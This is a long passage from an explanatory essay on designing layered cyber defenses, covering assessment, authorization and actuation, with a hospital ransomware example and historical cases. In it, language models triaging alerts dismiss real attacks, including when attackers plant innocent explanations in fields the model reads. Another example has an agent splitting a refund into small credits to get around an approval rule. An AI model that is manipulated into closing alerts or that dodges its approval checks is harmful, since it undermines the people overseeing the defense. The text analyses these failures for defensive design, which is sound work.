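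Officials and scientists disagreed about whether the 149 results were errors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015), DHS officials denied that they were false positives, arguing that the system had detected something real in the air, even if it was harmless. CDC scientists and other experts called them false positives. The two sides were judging different functions, since a positive could correctly indicate that certain DNA was present and still be wrong as a warning of an attack.

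BioWatch also has gaps that no assessor can fill. The DHS Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG 2021) found collectors in only 22 of the 50 states and tests for only 6 of the 14 biological agents known to be threats. (GAO counts the six as five because two are closely related.) It also found that as of 2018 the program had stopped holding routine full-scale exercises with the local committees, which had never handled a real attack. DHS's *CWMD 2025 Statistics* reports more than 1,300 BioWatch events, trainings and exercises in 2025 but doesn't give a separate figure for full-scale exercises.

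*DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection* (Camden, 2026) reports that DHS invited developers to compete to build algorithms that detect and identify biological threats. An algorithm that recognizes harmless relatives of threat agents could remove many false alarms, but it would be hard to measure how often it missed a real threat. As GAO points out, testers cannot release the real agents over a city, so they have to use harmless substitutes or laboratory chambers.

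### Language models as assessors

The 10,010 alerts a day in the hospital example are too many for people to check, because at five minutes each they would take more than a hundred analysts a full eight-hour shift. Language models could take over triage, the first decision on whether to close an alert or pass it on for a closer look.

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues at Virginia Tech, North Carolina State University and Google tested how well a model does this. They replayed four days of recorded network activity and drew 1,247 alerts from it, 225 of which came from an attack. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 received one alert at a time and could search the surrounding records before deciding. They organized its work in five ways, from a single pass with at most three searches to elaborate checking of its own conclusions. The single pass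 did best, but every approach dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

The model often mishandled searches that found nothing. When it searched step by step, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts if no search returned a record, but only 30.3% if at least one did. An empty search suggests that an alert is harmless only if an attack would probably have left a record in the place searched. Similarly, a radar that detects nothing should reassure a commander only if it covers the part of the sky where the missile would be.

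In one approach, the model reviewed its own decisions and corrected 16 errors, but it also turned 79 correct decisions into errors. It made 74 of these 95 changes without retrieving any new record. This is fairly direct evidence that a second look at the same evidence in the same context helps little.

The researchers then built AIDA, which divides assessment among four agents running on the same model. One plans the investigation and proposes a verdict, and another runs the searches. A third sees the evidence and the verdict, but not the reasoning behind it, and looks for contradictions and gaps. The fourth, a judge, then decides or asks for more evidence, and it needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. Judging from its published scores, it wrongly passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, compared with one for the single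 pass.

AIDA's result probably overstates its ability. The researchers designed it after studying failures on the same alerts they used to test it. In addition, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules about web-server errors that no harmless activity in the sample triggered. Passing on every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attacks with no false alarms, although only someone who already knew the answers could have written that instruction. The other approaches could have used the same pattern and still missed many attacks, so AIDA's structure seems to have helped. But the test does not show how it would handle attacks that resemble ordinary work.

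Attacks also made up 18% of these alerts, compared with 0.1% at the hospital. If AIDA performed equally well there, it would pass on about 9.6 real attacks and 117 false alarms a day, so only about 8% of those alerts would be real. Compared with the single pass, it would catch about 3.7 more attacks and let through about 108 more false alarms. It would be the better choice only if a miss did more than about 29 times as much harm as a false action. That figure is rough because the single pass made only one false alarm in the whole test. At the hospital's ratio of 10, the single pass would do less harm overall if every alert that got through led to isolation, even though it misses four attacks in ten.

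GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and later models have done better on other alerts. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized all 50 attacks in a set of 100 alerts and cleared 46 of the 50 false ones. GPT-5 judged 34 of 35 alerts correctly in another set, but it dismissed one of the five real attacks. Both sets are too small to estimate how often the models miss attacks. Claude was 96% accurate overall, but at the same error rate on false alarms it would wrongly pass on 8% of the hospital's, or 800 a day.

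*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested triage as the last stage of a complete defense in a simulated network modeled on Google's. A language model closed 90% of the false alarms it saw, but it also closed 31–44% of the attacks. It closed more attacks when the attacker wrote an innocent explanation into a field the model would read. With the hospital's numbers, an assessor that missed this many attacks would still be worth using as long as a miss did less harm than roughly 2,000 false actions, because there are so many false alarms.

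Canale addressed this by limiting in advance which alerts the model could close. Fixed rules sent the alerts with the highest risk scores straight to human analysts, and the model could close the others only if it reported a confidence of at least 90%. With Google's Gemini 4 as the model, 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model concluded. In three simulated runs, the model closed none of the 25 attacks left to it, and in three new runs it closed four. But the whole defense found only 61% of the attacks in the first three runs, and 17% when the attacks were of types that Canale had not used for tuning. These are best cases, because the simulation recorded every system's activity, which real networks rarely do.

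Under the limits, closing an alert needs permission, just as isolating a machine does. Because the rules run before the model and outside it, an attacker who manipulates the model into closing alerts still cannot make it close the ones with the highest risk scores.

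## Authorization: who or what may approve a response

Authorization takes the assessment as its starting point and decides whether the hospital permits this response, on this machine, at this time.

### What an authorizer checks

Whether a threat is real and whether a response is permitted are separate questions. An infected machine that feeds the monitors in intensive care is a real threat, but the defense is not permitted to isolate it immediately. Restarting a spare test workstation is permitted even if nothing is wrong with it. If one system answers both questions, it can treat high confidence in the threat as permission to act. A separate authorizer checks scope, proportion, legal authority and expiry.

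The scope of an approval is the exact action and target it covers. "Disconnect the radiology workstation from its switch port" has a clear scope, while "contain the infection" could cover many actions and targets. Rules about scope should name effects instead of particular commands. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that needs a person's approval for large refunds but could pay out the same sum through several small credits. Tallam therefore attaches the approval to the power to pay out money, whichever tool the agent uses. The hospital has the same problem, because a defense can cut off a machine by closing its port, blocking its address or disabling its accounts.

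A response is proportionate if it does less harm than the threat would and no milder response would be enough. Blocking only the type of connection that the ransomware uses to spread might protect the other machines and still let the scanner send its images. An authorizer that can only approve or reject an action can't suggest this narrower block. In Tallam's design, the authorizer can also pause an action, escalate it to a person, narrow the permissions behind it, modify its details, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back an action already taken.

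The hospital has legal authority to disconnect its own workstation. It may need the manufacturer's consent to disconnect a leased scanner, and nobody at the hospital can authorize breaking into the attacker's server. Authority also shrinks as one party delegates it to another. If the IT department authorizes the defense to isolate workstations and servers, and the defense authorizes a night service to isolate workstations and printers, the night service may isolate only workstations. Tallam calculates an agent's authority this way, as the permissions that every party in the chain holds.

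Each approval should have an end time and work only once, because it rests on evidence from a particular moment. Suppose that at 3:10 in the morning the authorizer approves isolating the radiology workstation, but a fault delays the message until 8:00. By then staff may have cleaned the machine, and the clinic may need it for patients.

### The Minuteman crew

The US Air Force's procedure for launching Minuteman nuclear missiles is the standard example of strict authorization. Two officers staff a launch control center, and neither can complete the procedure alone.

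A launch order arrives with an authorization code. The officers compare it with a Sealed Authenticator, a sealed envelope that contains a verification code. The envelopes are in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one of them. If both officers agree that the order is valid, each puts a launch key into the control panel and they turn the keys at the same time. The slots are too far apart for one person to reach both. The missiles do not launch until a crew in another launch control center has also verified the code and turned its own keys, so a launch takes four locks and four keys.

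Each part of the procedure blocks a different failure. The envelope lets the officers check an order against something they already had, so they don't have to rely on the order alone. The two locks stop one officer from reading the code in private and using it to forge an order that would fool the other. The distance between the slots physically enforces the rule, so it doesn't depend on anyone's obedience. The second crew protects against two officers who conspire or make the same mistake. In areas that no one may enter alone, the Air Force also requires each person to be able to recognize when the other is doing something incorrect or unauthorized, since a second person without that ability would add little.

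A hospital can copy much of this in software. Two approvers can run on separate machines under separate administrators, which serves the same purpose as the distance between the slots. Each can check the digital signature on an assessment against a key that the hospital installed beforehand, instead of trusting the sender's name in the message. Missile submarines keep some launch keys in safes whose combination nobody on board knows until it arrives with the launch order. Similarly, the hospital's authorizer could hold the credential needed to isolate a machine and release a short-lived credential with each approval.

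But the missile crew checks only that the order is genuine. The journalist Ron Rosenbaum has pointed out that nothing in the process checks whether a president who orders a launch is sane. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering for asking how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The two-person rule applies in the silos and submarines, but the president can order a launch alone. An AI approver that only checks signatures has the same limit, because it would accept a genuine request from an Assessment system that an attacker had fooled.

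### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose an approver approves 1% of the requests it should refuse and refuses 5% of those it should approve. Adding approvers changes both rates, and whether each rises or falls depends on how many approvers must agree.

| Rule | Wrongly approves | Wrongly refuses |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 1% | 5% |
| Two of two | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| One of two | 1.99% | 0.25% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.73% |
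| Three of five | 0.001% | 0.12% |

If both of two approvers must agree, they wrongly approve a request only when both make that mistake, with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. They wrongly refuse a good request when either says no, with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%. If one yes is enough, wrong approvals nearly double to 1.99% and wrong refusals fall to 0.25%. If two of three must agree, a wrong approval needs at least two wrong yeses, with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The same formula with 5% gives about 0.73% for wrong refusals. Requiring two of three therefore reduces both kinds of error compared with a single approver, which neither two-approver rule does.

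The best rule depends on the harm from each kind of error. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 requests deserve refusal. Compared with two of three, the two-of-two rule prevents about 0.02 wrong approvals and adds about 81 wrong refusals, so it is worth using only if a wrong approval does more than about 4,100 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. A nuclear launch plausibly meets that condition, but hardly any action in a hospital does. The one-of-two rule, which accepts a yes from either approver, prevents about 4.3 wrong refusals compared with two of three and adds about two wrong approvals. It is better if a wrong approval does less than about 2.2 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. The hospital could reasonably use one of two for its billing computers and two of three for intensive care.

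The rules also differ when an attacker takes over one approver. If that approver always says yes, it can authorize anything by itself under a one-of-two rule. Under two of two, the honest approver must also agree, and it wrongly approves only 1% of bad requests. Under two of three, the two honest approvers let through 1.99%. If the hijacked approver always says no, it blocks every response under two of two. Under two of three, the defense can still act, but only when both honest approvers agree, so it wrongly refuses 9.75% of good requests.

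These figures all assume that approvers make mistakes independently, but approvers that share a model or a source of information may not. Voting also takes time. For responses that can't wait for a vote, the hospital can give pre-authorization, which is permission in advance for a defined response under defined conditions.

### Writing the rules, applying them and reviewing the results

Authorization can also be divided by job, with one system writing the rules, another applying them to each request and a third reviewing the decisions. The system applying the rules then cannot loosen them to let a request through, and the reviewer does not check its own decisions.

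*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes dividing power among three branches in an economy of AI agents that belong to different people and trade with one another. The agents propose and vote on rules, which become smart contracts, programs on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) that run exactly as written. Ordinary software does the work under these contracts. Humans review the record and can freeze an agent or penalize its owner. The agents that write the rules can see how well the work went, but not what happened inside the software. The software receives the terms of a contract, but not the debate that produced it. The human reviewers can see the records and the votes, but cannot order any work. Humans also set the terms on which the agents are judged, such as how quickly a bad reputation fades, so the agents can't vote to make those terms easier.

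AgentCity also checks new rules before they take effect. Software tests each rule against the human-written constitution, then compares the finished contract with the approved proposal, value by value. A defense needs the same comparison, because approval gives no protection if the text that runs can differ from the approved text.

Ruan and Zhang's test is a planned experiment with 40 main simulations of 200 agents each. Halfway through each simulation, 15 hostile agents join, including five that vote as a bloc. The plan doesn't specify which language model will run the agents, and it replaces the human reviewers with fixed decision rules, so even good results would be little evidence of how well people would do the reviewing. The five bloc voters would submit identical ballots, which Ruan and Zhang acknowledge is the easiest kind of collusion to detect. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*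 (Ruan, 2026), an earlier statement of the framework, illustrates it with an imagined international settlement between financial institutions, in which an independent reviewer checks the work before any irreversible action. For a defense, review before action is better when the response cannot be undone, while later review is enough when the hospital can quickly reverse the response.

*A Three-Branch Checks-and-Balances Framework* (Chang, 2025) applies the same idea to what a language model writes. The model produces text, a component called DIKE sets limits on acceptable language, and a component called ERIS challenges DIKE's judgments to prevent excessive censorship. DIKE and ERIS argue over twelve rounds of rebuttal. The "contentiousness" requested in their prompts starts at 90% and is divided by 1.2 each round until it would fall below 10%. If the two components still disagree, a human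 moderator decides.

Chang's pilot study tested a narrow part of this. DIKE classified the emotional tone of 24 love letters and was 11.3 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4 without DIKE's method. Chang had planned to use hate speech, but GPT-4 and Google's Gemini refused to process it. The correct answers were averages of ratings from five students, GPT-4 and Gemini. Chang reports no figures on whether ERIS improved DIKE's decisions, the most important question for authorization. The branches are also not fully separate, because DIKE both sets the limits and decides whether a text breaks them, and GPT-4 generated DIKE's training data. Prompts that steer the debate toward agreement may also weaken an objection that should have stopped a dangerous action.

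The AAM/5C model, in Goujon (2026), *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, adds a fourth job. After one layer decides and another issues the permission, a checkpoint in front of the target system verifies the permission before letting the action through. Goujon claims this guarantees that every action that gets through carries a verified authorization, provided that the checkpoint sits on every path to an action, nobody has stolen the keys, and the action carried out is the one the checkpoint verified. The guarantee follows logically from the design, and Goujon reports no measurements.

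Unlike the owners in AgentCity, a hospital controls all of its services, so it has no reason to let them write their own rules. Its clinical and security staff can write the rules, software can apply them, and a separate system can review the results and alert the staff to any rule that keeps producing bad decisions. This handles a bad rule better than voting, because three approvers that correctly apply a bad rule will all give the same wrong answer.

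### One decision point that sees the whole plan

Tallam argues for concentrating authorization. In most companies, one action by an AI agent passes several independent checks. The firewall checks whether the connection is allowed, the identity system checks whether the account is valid, and separate tools check whether the computer is secure and whether the data may leave the company. Each check covers only part of the action, so an action can pass all of them and still break the company's rules. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to email outsiders, but not to email outsiders after reading the file.

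Tallam instead proposes a single decision point with access to the agent's whole plan, everyone who delegated authority to the agent, and the agent's earlier actions in the session. The firewall and the other tools only carry out its decisions. In the hospital, an attacker might plant false alerts about forty workstations on one ward. An authorizer that evaluates each request separately could approve all forty and shut down the ward, while one that tracks its earlier approvals could stop after the third and call a person.

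Tallam tested the design's decision-making program with simulated agents and enforcement tools. The program calculated the correct permissions for all 5,000 randomly generated chains of delegation and rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on more authority than the delegating party had. Decisions took between 5 and 15 millionths of a second on average, so checking the rules would add almost no delay. When Tallam replayed an attack that read a confidential file and then tried to email an outsider, the program reduced the agent's permissions. These results show that the rules work as specified when the program has correct information, but not how the design would handle real agents or attackers, which Tallam says should be tested next. The design's main advantage is that it can inspect an agent's plan before the agent starts to act, but Tallam notes that few agent systems let an outside program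 do this.

An attacker who controls the single decision point controls every decision. Tallam acknowledges that this "would be catastrophic" and assumes in the main analysis that it doesn't happen. The remaining protection is the record of decisions, which an auditor can check by running past decisions through the rules again and looking for mismatches. This could expose a hijacked authorizer if the attacker had not altered the records too, but only after the authorizer had approved something.

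Tallam's argument is strongest against several checks that each see only part of the action, and much weaker against several approvers that each see all of it. A hospital could give three approvers the whole plan and the full history and require two to agree, which would keep the complete view without making a single approver the point of attack. All three would still need an accurate history, though, and whoever supplies it could mislead them all. A single decision point is also compatible with a split defense, since Tallam separates deciding from carrying out as strictly as any of the other proposals.

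### One false screen for every signer

On February 21, 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The money was in a wallet that required at least three people to sign each transaction, and the required signers signed. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs how the attackers got the signatures.

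Bybit's signers viewed and approved transactions on a website run by a company called Safe. The attackers broke into a Safe developer's computer and changed the website's code. The site still worked normally for other customers. When a Bybit signer approved a routine transfer, the code saved a copy of the real transaction, swapped in a different one for signing, and then put the original back. The next signer therefore received the expected transfer with a signature for a different transaction. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that investigators found the same altered code on all three signers' systems. *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*, The Block's report on the same investigation, says investigators found no break-in to Bybit's own systems.

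The signed transaction ran the attackers' program, which moved no money but replaced the address where the wallet looks up its own rules. From then on the wallet ran the attackers' code, and they emptied it.

If the three signers had each had an independent 1% chance of approving the theft, all three would have approved it once in a million attempts. But they relied on the same website, so one change to its code was enough to mislead all three. Their signing devices also displayed the transaction, but showed the important part as code that people cannot read and that looked much like the code for a legitimate transaction. Bybit had also approved a similar kind of operation in January. Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers approved the messages without checking them carefully, and that designers should expect people to do this. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of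 the ACM, gives a similar account from the analysis company Chainalysis.

Goujon's guarantee would not have helped, because its conditions can hold throughout a theft like this one. The wallet checked the signatures, which were genuine and matched the transaction it ran. The only error was that the signers misunderstood the transaction.

Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit could have run its own service to check signed transactions against fixed rules. A rule allowing the wallet to send money only by ordinary transfer and only to Bybit's own addresses would have blocked this transaction on both counts. The service would have checked the signed data itself, so the false screen would not have affected the result. The rule would need an exception for operations like the one in January, and an attacker might try to use that exception. An AI approver that reads a summary of the proposed response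 relies on a description that could be false, as the signers did. It needs to see the exact command that Actuation will run, and the hospital needs to make sure that the approval covers only that command.

### Approving the machine's own verdict

In two shootdowns during the 2003 Iraq war, approval failed even though the display worked as its designers intended. The US Army's Patriot system tracks objects in the air, classifies them and can launch missiles at them. On March 23 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew members. On April 2 another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had classified both aircraft as enemy missiles.

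According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary on the Tornado (2004), Patriot mistook the aircraft for a missile that homes in on radars. The programmed criteria for such missiles were very broad because they had to cover the many kinds in use around the world. The system asked the aircraft to identify itself electronically and received no answer. The crew, trained to react quickly and trust the system, had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defense. If they had waited, the summary says, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

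The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but during the war Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so almost everything in the air was friendly. The board also found that the electronic identification system had performed poorly, and that a battery could be very isolated because the different air defense systems shared little information. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support this.

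A crew's approval could have added other evidence and knowledge of the rules for firing to the machine's classification. The crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no other evidence. They knew the rules, but the rules let them fire in self-defense at an incoming missile, so the machine's classification of the Tornado as a missile also gave them permission to fire. In practice the machine both assessed the threat and authorized the response. The same would happen at the hospital if its rule were to isolate any machine that Assessment labels as infected and its authorizer looked only at the label.

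### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, in which an AI system identifies people by comparing features such as their faces with a database, typically at a distance and without their involvement. An organization using such a system may not act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only check whether a person is who they claim to be, such as face unlock on a phone.

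This is a two-of-two rule, with the benefits and drawbacks shown in the table above. It makes a wrong match much less likely to lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, but it also makes a correct match more likely to go unused. The law allows an exception where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, fields in which a wrong match can do some of the greatest harm.

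The word "separately" is the law's main protection against approval without real checking, but it does not require the two people to use different evidence. Two officers can each compare the same blurred image with the same suggested photograph, both knowing that the system has already reported a match. The two-person rule does not require either of them to consider evidence from outside the system, such as where the identified person was at the time. Article 14 also requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output.

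The rule was due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, 2026, and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new date is December 2, 2027, for biometric identification and the other uses that the Act lists as high-risk.

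## Actuation: the system that carries out a response and cannot choose it

An approval takes effect only when Actuation, a program with access to the hospital's network switches, acts on it. Actuation has the most dangerous power in the defense, so its designers should leave it as little choice as possible. It either carries out the approved response or refuses, and it never picks a different response or a different machine. Each approval covers one exact command, such as closing port 14 on a particular switch, so ordinary software can carry it out. Actuation probably should not contain any AI, because engineers can read ordinary software line by line and test it.

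### One approval, from arrival to report

Suppose Authorization decides at 3:10 a.m. to approve isolating the radiology workstation. It sends Actuation a short record containing the command to close port 14, an expiry time of 3:15 and a serial number. It attaches a digital signature, a code that only the holder of Authorization's secret key could have computed from that record.

Actuation checks the approval's signature against a key that the hospital's staff installed beforehand. A valid signature shows who issued the approval and that nobody has altered it, because changing port 14 to port 15 would make the signature invalid. Actuation then compares the command it is about to run with the approved one, checks the time, and confirms that the serial number is not in its list of used approvals. If any check fails, it refuses and reports the refusal, since a series of bad approvals may mean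 that someone is forging them.

If every check succeeds, Actuation adds the serial number to the list, closes the port and queries the switch to confirm that the port is closed. It records the result in a log that it can add to but not edit, and reports back to the other systems. The report needs an "unknown" result as well as "closed" and "still open", because the switch may not answer and the port may still be open.

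The order of the steps matters if Actuation crashes halfway. If it closed the port first and crashed before recording the serial number, it would treat the approval as unused after restarting and act again. Recording first prevents a second action, but a crash between the two steps then means no action at all. Closing a port that is already closed changes nothing, so either order works for the hospital. But a second interceptor missile would be wasted and might hit something else, so the software should record the serial number before launching. Authorization can issue a new approval if nothing happened.

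*Faramesh* reports measurements of a design like this. Its software puts each proposed action into a standard form, computes a fingerprint of it (a short number that changes if the action changes), and runs the action only with a signed approval for that fingerprint. When 64 parallel processes submitted the same action a million times, it never ran twice. Checking and recording a decision took a median of about 2 milliseconds, and less than 10 milliseconds in 95% of cases, so these checks would barely delay a defense.

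The evidence is thin, though. The company behind the design ran the tests, on one computer. *Faramesh* claims that no action can run without an approval, yet by its own measure about 7 in every 10,000 attempted actions ran without one in normal operation. The paper attributes these to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced on purpose. That may be right, but the claim remains unproven even on a single machine.

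### Changes between approval and execution

What an approval refers to can change between Authorization granting it and Actuation acting on it. Suppose the approval identifies the workstation by its network address. Networks reassign addresses, so a few minutes later the same address may belong to a laptop in the emergency department, and Actuation would isolate the wrong machine with a valid approval. An attacker can also cause the change. If the approval names a script, anyone who can edit the script after the approval decides what Actuation does.

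The remedy is to tie the approval to the thing itself, such as the workstation's hardware identity and a fingerprint of the script's contents. Actuation has to compute the fingerprint from the copy it is about to run, because otherwise the script it runs could differ from the one it checked. How strict the match should be is a matter of judgment. In an example from *Faramesh*, three differently written requests to send an email count as the same action, including one with an extra space at the end of the message. That is convenient for email, but one character can change the meaning of a command, so a defense is better off requiring an exact match and a new approval when anything differs.

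Approvals in *Faramesh* also include the version of the rules and a fingerprint of the system's state, and stop working if either has changed. For the hospital, the fingerprint mainly needs to cover which machine is connected to the port and whether a patient depends on it. A fingerprint of the whole network would invalidate every approval within seconds, because something on the network is always changing.

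Expiry and single use stop Actuation from acting on an approval after its evidence is out of date, and they also protect against copied approvals. An attacker who copies the 3:10 approval as it crosses the network has a correctly signed order to cut off the radiology workstation. If the approval worked repeatedly, the attacker could close the port again every time the staff reopened it. Single use makes Actuation reject an approval it has already carried out, and expiry makes it reject an old one that it is receiving for the first time.

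Authorization may also need to withdraw an approval, for example if Assessment finds the equipment inventory on the IT calendar at 3:12. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes an architecture, without measurements, that includes both expiry and revocation whenever one agent hands authority to another. A defense needs both, because a withdrawal message can get lost, while an expiry time inside the approval takes effect even if the link is down.

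### The confused deputy

Checking approvals is not enough if someone can trick Actuation into using its power in some other way. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

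Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found none that worked. The compiler could refuse to write customers' output to its own directory, but some customers might have a legitimate reason to put a file there. It could reject the billing file by name, but then someone would have to update the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. The underlying problem was that the compiler had permission from the customer to write the customer's files and from the company to write the statistics, but could not specify which permission it was using. Tymshare added a way to choose between the two, and soon found that some programs needed more than two.

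Actuation could end up in the same position. Suppose it also saves copies of suspicious files as evidence, in a location that Detection specifies. A hijacked Detection system could specify the file that lists used serial numbers. Actuation has permission to write there, so it would overwrite the list, and any copied approval that had not yet expired would work again. This would happen without anyone breaking into Actuation and without Actuation exceeding its permissions.

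Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies an object and gives permission to use it. The compiler would get one token for the statistics file from the company and another for the output file from the customer. A customer without a token for the billing file could not make the compiler write there. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved in a formal model that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access control and are not just another way to record the same permissions. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from the security vendor Semgrep, predicts that AI agents will multiply confusable deputies "at superhuman rates" and recommends capabilities as the remedy.

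If the short-lived credential that Authorization could release with each approval worked only on port 14, and the switch itself checked it, the credential would be a capability. Actuation would then have no permanent access to any port, so an attacker who tricked it or stole its passwords would gain very little. The system that issues the credentials would control access instead, and would need at least as much protection as Actuation did. Capabilities also don't prevent honest mistakes, because an approval based on a false alarm releases an equally valid credential.

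### What to do when no approval comes

Every defense needs a safe default for when a message, an approval or a link is missing. For example, in most pressurized water reactors, the most common type of nuclear reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. The rods absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. If the protection system cuts the current, the magnets release the rods, which fall into the core within seconds. A blackout or a broken wire has the same effect, so the reactor shuts down without anyone sending a command. An unnecessary shutdown costs the owner some electricity sales, a small loss compared with failing to stop a reactor in trouble.

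Even in a reactor, this approach works only for stopping the chain reaction. The fuel keeps producing heat afterward, so it is dangerous for the cooling system to stop. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling and three cores melted.

Saltzer and Schroeder recommended refusing access unless someone has explicitly permitted it, partly because legitimate users complain about mistakes, which brings them to light quickly. *Faramesh* follows the same rule, and its software refused or postponed the action in all 200 tests of timeouts and emergency stops. This suits an agent that makes payments, because a postponed payment can go out later. But many defenses resemble the cooling system. When a defense fails to isolate an infected machine, nobody complains until the ransom note appears.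 Under this rule, an attacker who can cut the link between Authorization and Actuation can also switch the defense off. The opposite default, isolating a machine unless Authorization objects, would let the same attacker take hospital machines offline by raising false alerts and cutting the link.

The best default when the link goes silent depends on the losses and on how likely the threat is at that point. With the hospital's usual losses, isolating the machine is better when the probability of an attack is above about 9%. Of the alerts that get through both Detection and Assessment, 8.6% are real, so leaving the machine connected is narrowly better. Of those that also get through the third check, 64% are real, so isolating it is better. For a machine that feeds monitors in intensive care, the hospital might lose 50,000 units by isolating a healthy one, instead of 1,000. The threshold would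 then be 83%, and Actuation should leave the machine connected even after the third check. The staff have to settle these defaults for each machine in advance, because the defaults apply only when nobody can be asked.

A missing reply is also evidence, but it is ambiguous. If replies go missing twice as often during real attacks, the 8.6% probability of an attack rises to about 16%, and isolation becomes the better default. But links also fail when a flood of alerts overloads them, and most of those alerts may be false. A limited, reversible holding action can reduce the harm from a wrong default. Actuation could block only the workstation's file-sharing connections for ten minutes while it tries a second link, if staff had authorized this beforehand.

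### Limits that an approval cannot override

Actuation should reject some commands even when the approval is valid, because Authorization can be wrong or hijacked. The hospital's staff set fixed rules for which commands to reject, so Actuation has no discretion.

A rate limit might allow five isolations in ten minutes and then stop until a person resets it. An attacker who controlled Authorization could then cut off five machines before someone noticed, instead of the whole hospital. A sound authorizer would also count its approvals, but Actuation needs its own count in case the authorizer is hijacked. However, ransomware can infect more than five machines in ten minutes, and an attacker could use up the allowance with false alerts. A better limit would depend on how much harm the isolations could do. For example, Actuation might isolate any number of office computers but never more than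 a quarter of the machines on one ward.

A scope limit restricts which machines Actuation can reach, and it is strongest when enforced outside Actuation's own software. If the switches that serve intensive care have no account for Actuation, even an attacker who has taken it over cannot use its access to disconnect them. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, a single-author preprint from September 2026, reports that separating planning, approval, execution and audit cut the success rate of harmful actions from 98.3% to 7.7% and led to the refusal of 11.1% of harmless tasks. A substantial part of the drop in harmful actions came from an operating-system sandbox, which limits what any approved action can reach.

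To make closing a port reversible, Actuation can save the port's settings first and reopen it after four hours unless someone renews the isolation. This keeps a healthy machine from staying isolated because everyone forgot about it, but it also reconnects an infected machine if nobody renews its isolation, so the staff should choose this default carefully.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

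On January 8, 2020, an Iranian air defense unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 a few minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. The unit's safe default was not to fire, but this was only a written rule.

About four hours earlier, Iran had launched ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed US troops. Expecting a counterattack, it put its air defenses on the highest alert and stationed mobile missile launchers near Tehran's international airport, which stayed open. According to Iran, one launcher's direction system was 105 degrees out of alignment, which made an airliner climbing away from the airport look like a target approaching from the direction of Iraq.

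Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) reconstructs the shootdown, partly from the reports of Iran's accident investigators. The airliner took off at 6:12. At 6:13:56 the launcher's operator probably mistook it for a cruise missile. At 6:14:19, by Iran's account, he tried to send its details to the Coordination Center, the command post that had to verify targets and give the order to fire. The message never appeared in the center's recordings. Twenty seconds later, having received no reply, he fired. He fired a second missile thirty seconds after the first, and the airliner crashed at 6:18:23.

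OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752* quotes the rule from Iran's July 2020 report that an operator who cannot reach the center and has received no order to fire is "not authorised to fire". WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020) notes that air traffic controllers could see the airliner following its assigned path.

The launcher had its own radar, missiles, and an operator to judge what the radar detected. Only authorization came from elsewhere, and the launcher could fire without it. If firing had required a code from the Coordination Center, the unit could not have fired either missile after the message was lost. The same lock would also have stopped it from shooting down a real cruise missile while its link was out, so a military that expects attacks on its communications has a reason not to fit one. The case for a lock was still strong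 at this spot. Thirty flights had already landed at or left the airport that morning, and no American attack came.

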